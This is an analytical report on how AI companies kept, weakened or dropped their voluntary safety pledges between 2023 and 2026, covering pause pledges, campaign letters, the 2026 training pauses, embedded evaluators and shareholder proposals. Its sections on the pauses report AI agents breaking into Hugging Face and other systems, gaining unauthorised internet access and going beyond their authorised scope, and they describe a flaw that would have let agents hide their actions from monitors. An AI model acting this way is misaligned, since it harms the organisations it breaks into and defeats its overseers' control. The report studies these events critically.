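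These grades are based on what the experts think companies should do, not on what the companies promised. A company that promised nothing could fail without breaking a commitment. OpenAI's C is therefore compatible with the 83% it received from Wang and colleagues.

The experts' standards are also open to dispute. The institute campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI, and it chose the panel. One reviewer was Stuart Russell, who thinks the leading developers are risking human extinction. Another was Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. A reviewer who thought extinction very unlikely would probably have given the companies higher grades. The panel's members know the subject well and may still be right, but their C+ should be read as a judgment by critics of the industry.

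The institute openly aims to create reputational pressure that offsets the rewards for putting profit before safety. It has had some success in getting companies to answer questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies completed the survey for the first time in the previous edition. However, completing a survey takes little effort. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth might reflect the pressure, but Meta could have had its own reasons to improve.

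The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. This is the most important finding about voluntary promises, and it doesn't depend on anyone's grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

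### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A much smaller promise caused trouble for Google in 2025. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new model it released. In Seoul it had also promised to be open about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders such as governments took part in the assessments.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Within days anyone could use it for free. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a six-page summary, which critics said lacked detail, and at the end of the month it published a longer version.

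That August, sixty British parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, had organised the letter. It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to disclose which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

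Google could say this because the promises set no deadline and left the meaning of a release vague. Read literally, they allowed a report to come three weeks late. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and a company that can call a product used by the public "experimental" can postpone its report for as long as it likes. If Google had finished its safety tests before the launch, publishing the results would have delayed it by a few days at most. If it hadn't, launching the model before finishing the tests was a more serious problem than the missing report.

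Google published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks, the same day it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The letter may have helped, but by then Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires them to document their models' risks. Legal pressure is therefore at least as good an explanation for the improvement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

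Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a promise that could have set the company back by far more than a few days. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Models at level 2, such as the Claude of that time, showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would make it substantially easier to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or would show early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

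Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

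The policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet its own standard for level 3, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full safeguards in May 2025. It later said that the policy had led it to develop them. Anthropic described the burden as manageable, and no pause was necessary.

Anthropic also missed some of its requirements. After the first year, it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal, which seems fair for a delay of three days. It then changed the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee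 stealing the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A company that writes its own rules can always change one it is about to break, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or found the rule inconvenient.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, explaining that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but dropped its pledge to stop if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough.

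Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the promise was that someone worse would build the technology if it didn't. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected competition to make keeping the promise harmful in the future.

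Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results weren't persuasive. The US government had meanwhile begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

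Williams and Freund add that the old policy rewarded the company for not noticing danger. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause, the people judging this have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had led people to rely on the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him on more than a dozen occasions that the company was binding itself in this way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it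 broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI labs as worthless.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise had been conditional for well over a year. The original policy had a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

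Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that the company change its pledge openly rather than quietly break it. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model, because breaking the old pledge would have caused a scandal. They also expected other companies to use the change as an excuse.

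Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it came to expect that pausing would hurt the company badly, which is when such a promise matters most. Withdrawing it openly was still better than breaking it secretly. In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up its two limits on military use, even though it risked losing every customer that sells to the Pentagon. One plausible reason for the difference is that the refusal threatened part of its business, while a long pause would have threatened its place at the frontier, on which most of the business depends.

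### What replaced the promise

Anthropic will still delay what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Either condition would be hard to establish because AI companies hide their unreleased work, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has been met.

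Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. The reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security.

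The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained some direct power from these changes. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous too, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Since late April the trust can also ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Outside review is otherwise mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot of important information. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy, but doesn't need its approval.

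A Risk Report gives critics specific claims to dispute, which the old pledge didn't. But a company could still publish a frank account of a serious danger and release the model the same day.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. The company added in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

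OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for adjusting the company's safety requirements in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

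Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The danger is that the least careful developer in the industry would in effect set OpenAI's minimum safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI requires 80 but a careless rival releases a similar model at 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own judgment about overall risk would stop it, and the drop would become easier to justify as the world got more dangerous, because one more risky model would add less to the total.

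The requirement of a public acknowledgment is a real improvement on a silent retreat, because it tells critics when to object. These are the exceptions side by side:

| Framework | What allows the developer to do less | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing catastrophe | Consult government authorities and present its case publicly as far as possible |
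| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, since the strongest safeguards are only recommendations | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |

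OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its rules after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. She wrote that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing, a substantial expense that the breach explains better than any promise does. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the framework from April 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had not updated it before the model reached that level.

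### The September 2026 accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor would check that these controls worked, and a board committee would receive the findings and make sure the company fixed any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as stating that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

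The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

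The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. It provides for auditors, whereas the earlier commitments included no plan for checking whether companies kept them. But the auditors report to the company's board, and neither press account mentions a duty to publish their findings or any circumstance in which a company would have to hold back a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so that part of the accord called for little change at either company.

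Some of the older promises have become law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and the EU's rules all require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic reasonably counts this as a success for its policy, since legislators borrowed the idea from the companies' voluntary frameworks. The companies now keep separate documents for what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, says that the company's older framework will continue to define its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI can still change the promises that go beyond the law whenever it likes.

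The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026. And SB 53 mostly holds a developer to rules it chose itself. A company that wants weaker safeguards can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

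## Calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

About six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI each suspended some of their training. By then, campaigners had been asking AI companies to stop for more than three years. But the pauses lasted only weeks and began only after the companies' own models had done things that nobody had authorised, so the campaigners' appeals may have had little influence on the decisions.

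### Two letters from campaigners

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, is better known for its open letters. Max Tegmark and four others founded it in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

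No leading developer paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but he was correcting the campaigners' misunderstanding of his plans, not making a concession to them. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing the letter.

Executives were willing to sign a milder statement that didn't require them to give anything up. At the end of May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

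The letter also divided people who distrusted the companies. Timnit Gebru and several other researchers objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected the people the industry was already harming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. This time the signatories held very different political views, and included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical pastor who has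 advised Trump.

Six days later Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November Microsoft set up a team to pursue superintelligence and promised to keep the technology under human control. The superintelligence statement was also harder to apply than the 2023 letter. A lab knows whether it is trying to build something more powerful than GPT-4, but there is no agreed test for when a company has begun developing superintelligence. A company could therefore work towards it one model at a time and deny at every step that the proposed ban applied.

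### Appeals from inside the companies

By 2026 much of the pressure to slow down came from people who worked at the labs. In July employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to back an international effort to pace the automated development of frontier AI "deliberately". Christian (2026) reported in *Experts* that close to 1,400 people had signed by late September, including the Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark.

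The signatories addressed their request to governments and did not ask their employers to stop alone, so engineers could sign and go back to training the next model without contradicting themselves. This made the statement easy to sign and gave the companies no request to refuse. The signatures were still somewhat informative, because many signatories own shares that a real slowdown might make less valuable, and their employers now know how many of them say they want one.

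Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He has warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press report *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (ABC News, 2026). In the essay, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

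Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. This did not break a promise, because Amodei had not offered to slow down alone. His essay is not outside guidance, because he runs Anthropic and owns part of it. It is closer to the conditional promises that game theorists have studied, and it will slow Anthropic down only if the other companies or their governments accept the condition.

On 28 September a journalist on the papal plane asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. He said people needed to "sit down and talk about" the problem and the experts' concerns were not "fake news". He also warned against letting power, competition and the race towards artificial general intelligence dictate how AI develops, according to Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*. The encyclical had called for a slower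 pace, but on the plane he didn't ask any company to pause or say how long a pause should last.

Leo was relying on specialists. Brian Green, who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, similarly told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment. Deferring to them is sensible on technical questions, but it means the Church was partly passing on the industry's warnings when it warned in September about AI escaping human control.

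### Who refused, and why

President Trump has called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. He told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in". He argues that America has to stay ahead of China and is also reluctant to hold back an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

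The argument about China is a good one against slowing down alone, but it is weaker against the employees' statement, which asked for an international effort. That month, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to explore a system for notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security. "Hoax" is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A sceptic can accept those admissions and still doubt the larger fear, since breaking into a few companies is much less serious than taking over the internet.

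Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason. On 15 September, as ETV Bharat reported, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every company holds back its own unsafe models, nobody has to negotiate a common pace or trust a rival to keep to it. This works only if companies judge their own models honestly when a delay would be expensive. It also doesn't answer Amodei's complaint that the whole field may be moving faster than safety research even if every model passes its tests.

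Others in the industry had already rejected the pope's advice in May. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, agreed with Leo that AI should respect human dignity but opposed regulating it, according to Aleteia's *The Vatican’s long argument with Silicon Valley* (2026). Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom, called the encyclical a "bad take". Yet Meta, Google and Amazon had sent representatives to see Leo before he published it, so they evidently gave his opinion some weight.

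### What the companies stopped

The restraints came within about two months of each other. Most of the training involved was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards it for succeeding.

| Company | Announced or reported | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
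| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Break-ins by its models during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | At most 11 days for training | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

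The dates and terms of the August pauses come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters repeated the Wall Street Journal's news about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI attributed the September pause to a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed.

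These pauses were very different from the one campaigners asked for in 2023. OpenAI's August and September training pauses add up to less than four weeks, though the large run may have been on hold for longer. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its rivals carried on. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still suspended.

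The August pauses don't seem to have slowed OpenAI's business much either. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. How much bigger depends on how many customers would have paid for the new model instead of the old one, which outsiders don't know.

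OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). It had barred the models from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, and the company fixed them.

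A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, described further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. When training restarted, the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that it was safe. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause that others could check.

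The October news was about training. The Straits Times mentions no release date for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could resume training and continue for months without releasing that model. Releases across the industry had never stopped.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by mid-October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture.

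Accenture is an awkward choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while having other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may still do the job well, but a critical report could risk its other income from Anthropic. METR has less to lose, although it depends on Anthropic for access.

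OpenAI took longer. In October it fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and the dismissals may discourage employees from doing so, whatever the reason for them.

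On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

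The agreements were in place by late November, but it isn't clear how much of the work had begun. Apollo had not said when its pilot would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and the pilots offer much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that Apollo's staff can ask to speak with others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

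The terms do give the evaluators one important protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how the removals weaken its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI was embedding evaluators "when no one was forcing" it to, but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

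ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded instead that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI linked the pilots to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company the same week that ITPro covered the agreements. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit can't be the reason it sought evaluators. Amodei's essay can't be the origin of outside access either, because METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators may have gained more access, or gained it sooner, because of the essay.

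### Did the appeals contribute to the pauses?

The incidents explain the pauses well. OpenAI and Anthropic had not paused despite years of appeals to slow down, but they did so within weeks of discovering what their models had done. They suspended the kinds of work that had gone wrong, such as cybersecurity tests and training with tools. OpenAI resumed once it believed it had repaired its defences, whereas someone who wanted a slower pace for society's sake would have had reason to wait longer.

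Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI staff noticed warning signs in June, before the Hugging Face attack, but saw no need to stop the test. The letters of 2023 and 2025 and the pope's encyclical had already appeared, but they did not lead anyone to stop it. The staff may have misjudged the danger rather than ignored it, though, in which case a stronger conscience wouldn't have helped.

The Federal Trade Commission had also begun an inquiry into the AI labs before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios. A Senate investigation followed in September. Bonta's lawsuit, which alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", came after the pauses had ended, but OpenAI could have foreseen something like it. A company in that position has selfish reasons to pause, because another break-in would bring more lawsuits and drive away customers.

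But the appeals may have influenced how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to incidents. The companies could have fixed the faulty tests and kept training instead of pausing. Tegmark argued in The Guardian in September 2023 that his institute's letter had made it socially acceptable to voice fears about AI. On this view, three years of campaigning had made a pause look like a responsible decision instead of an admission of failure, so an executive who needed one in August 2026 could announce it without alarming investors.

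In February 2019, four years before the campaigners' first letter, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later. The idea of restraint therefore didn't originate with the campaigners, but their letters could still have made restraint easier to defend once far more money was involved.

Employees are a more plausible route for outside moral guidance than letters. They decide whether a strange test result is worth reporting and how loudly to complain if nobody acts on it. Those who arrive worried about AI, because of what they have read or whom they studied with, bring outside standards into decisions that no bishop or campaigner hears about. Formosa Deportiva notes that Amodei's essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers. Their departures may have pushed him to write it, though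 he had been warning about these risks for years.

It is harder to show that the employees' standards came from outside. The nearly 1,400 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may have done so because of what they saw at work, and might have signed even if no campaigner had written a letter. Influence also ran from the industry to the pope. An employee, a friar and a computer scientist who all want a slower pace may have influenced each other, or each may have reached that view independently from the same evidence.

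Records of who proposed each pause, and what they argued, would help separate these explanations. If engineers and lawyers asked for time to repair a fault, the incident is enough to explain the decision. If staff had been pressing for a pause before the incident and managers gave in afterwards, the norms mattered too. The strongest evidence for the norms would come from a company that stopped training a powerful model when nothing had gone wrong and no official was asking questions, or one that stayed paused after fixing the fault.

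Comparing companies could also help. If companies with many signatories paused longer after similar incidents than companies with few, that would suggest employees made a difference, although the reason may instead be that cautious people choose to work for cautious companies. The comparison would need more cases than 2026 has provided, and companies would have to disclose incidents that didn't lead them to pause.

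GPT-6.1 Astra is the most promising case to investigate because OpenAI held it back after internal tests, before it could cause a public incident. But the tests followed a summer of break-ins, when the company had good reason to fear another. Employees could explain whether OpenAI acted out of conscience or to avoid a lawsuit. Apollo's researchers may hear the answer while working at OpenAI, but they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

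## Religious investors and shareholder votes

A shareholder proposal is harder for a company to ignore than an open letter, because US rules generally require the company to print the proposal and let the other shareholders vote on it. Churches have filed such proposals since 1971, when the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to leave South Africa. Religious orders and church pension funds now use them to question Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft about AI.

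### How a proposal works

An order of nuns that invests for its members' retirement may own shares in Alphabet. Under Rule 14a-8, a federal regulation, the order can submit a proposal of up to 500 words if it has held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Alphabet must send the proposal to all voting shareholders before the annual meeting unless it has grounds to exclude it. The board usually includes a reply urging shareholders to vote against the proposal.

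A shareholder proposal usually doesn't bind the company, even if it wins a majority vote. State law generally leaves directors to run the company, so filers word most proposals as requests. Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can still feel pressure to take them seriously. Directors who ignore a popular request may lose votes when they stand for re-election.

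Much of the bargaining happens in private. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a coalition of more than 300 institutional investors, including religious orders, pension funds and asset managers, representing over $4 trillion. Its members usually talk to a company first and file a proposal if the talks stall, according to ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026). The company often then offers to negotiate. If it agrees to the main requests, the investors withdraw the proposal before a vote, so a list of votes leaves out many of the successes. Katie McCloskey of Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, played down the importance of vote totals when she spoke to Global Sisters Report.

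ICCR's members filed 436 proposals in the 2026 season and withdrew 58 of them in return for commitments. Two of the agreements concerned AI. CVS Health, the pharmacy chain, agreed to disclose more about its use of AI and to take steps to ensure that its board had enough expertise. Equifax, which sells data about consumers, agreed to disclose the risks and opportunities of its AI. Neither company trains frontier models, and ICCR does not report that either gave up a product.

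### Votes on AI from 2024 to 2026

Most AI proposals at the large technology companies have also asked for reports. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. Based on the figures in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), 17.6% of the votes cast for or against the proposal supported it. A request for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising received 18.6% support, and a proposal about AI principles and board oversight received 7.4%. At Amazon, a proposal for a committee of independent directors to address AI risks received about 10%.

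That result may understate how many people with money in Amazon wanted the committee. PensionBee, a pension provider, found that 45% of its customers supported it, according to FF News. Savers who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's managers, who may disagree with them.

Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The proposals also changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors care less about AI. One in 2026 asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers and got almost no votes. Another asked the company to report on how it would meet its climate goals while building data centres for AI, and got 18.4%, down from 20.1%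 for the same request the year before.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed some of the more popular proposals. It asked companies to report on the risks of using data unethically to train AI. The proposal won about 36% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2024, then 9.9% at Meta in 2025 and 10.2% there in 2026.

In 2025, more than 26% of shareholder votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers, including armed forces, from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, is leading the proposal this year. The order and 55 other shareholders hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, while last year's filers held $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft's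 board opposes the proposal, and shareholders will vote on 8 December.

### Adjusting for the founders' votes

At Alphabet and Meta, these percentages greatly understate support among ordinary shareholders, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. If insiders cast 60% of the votes at a company, all against a proposal, and it gets 18% overall, then 45% of the outside votes (18 out of 40) were in favour. The proposal would have failed even if every outsider had supported it.

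The calculation should use the insiders' share of the votes cast, which is larger than their share of all possible votes when some outsiders don't vote. Alphabet's ten-vote Class B shares carry 58.9% of the company's votes, but they made up about 68% of those cast on shareholder proposals in June 2026 if their owners used them all. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells financial data, assumes that they did, and that they always sided with the board:

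| Request to Alphabet, 2026 | Filed by or for | All votes | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for all shares | NorthStar's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals and data-centre power | Trillium's global equity fund | 7.3% | 22.6% |
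| AI oversight in a board committee's charter | United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The adjustment can reverse a comparison between companies. Amazon gives each share one vote, so the 18.4% for its climate proposal needs little correction. Alphabet's training-data proposal looks less popular at 12.2%, but its support among outside investors was probably about twice that.

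By these estimates, the church pension plan's proposal on board oversight lost badly among outside investors too. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to tell a board how to organise itself unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. That may explain why they prefer proposals that ask only for information.

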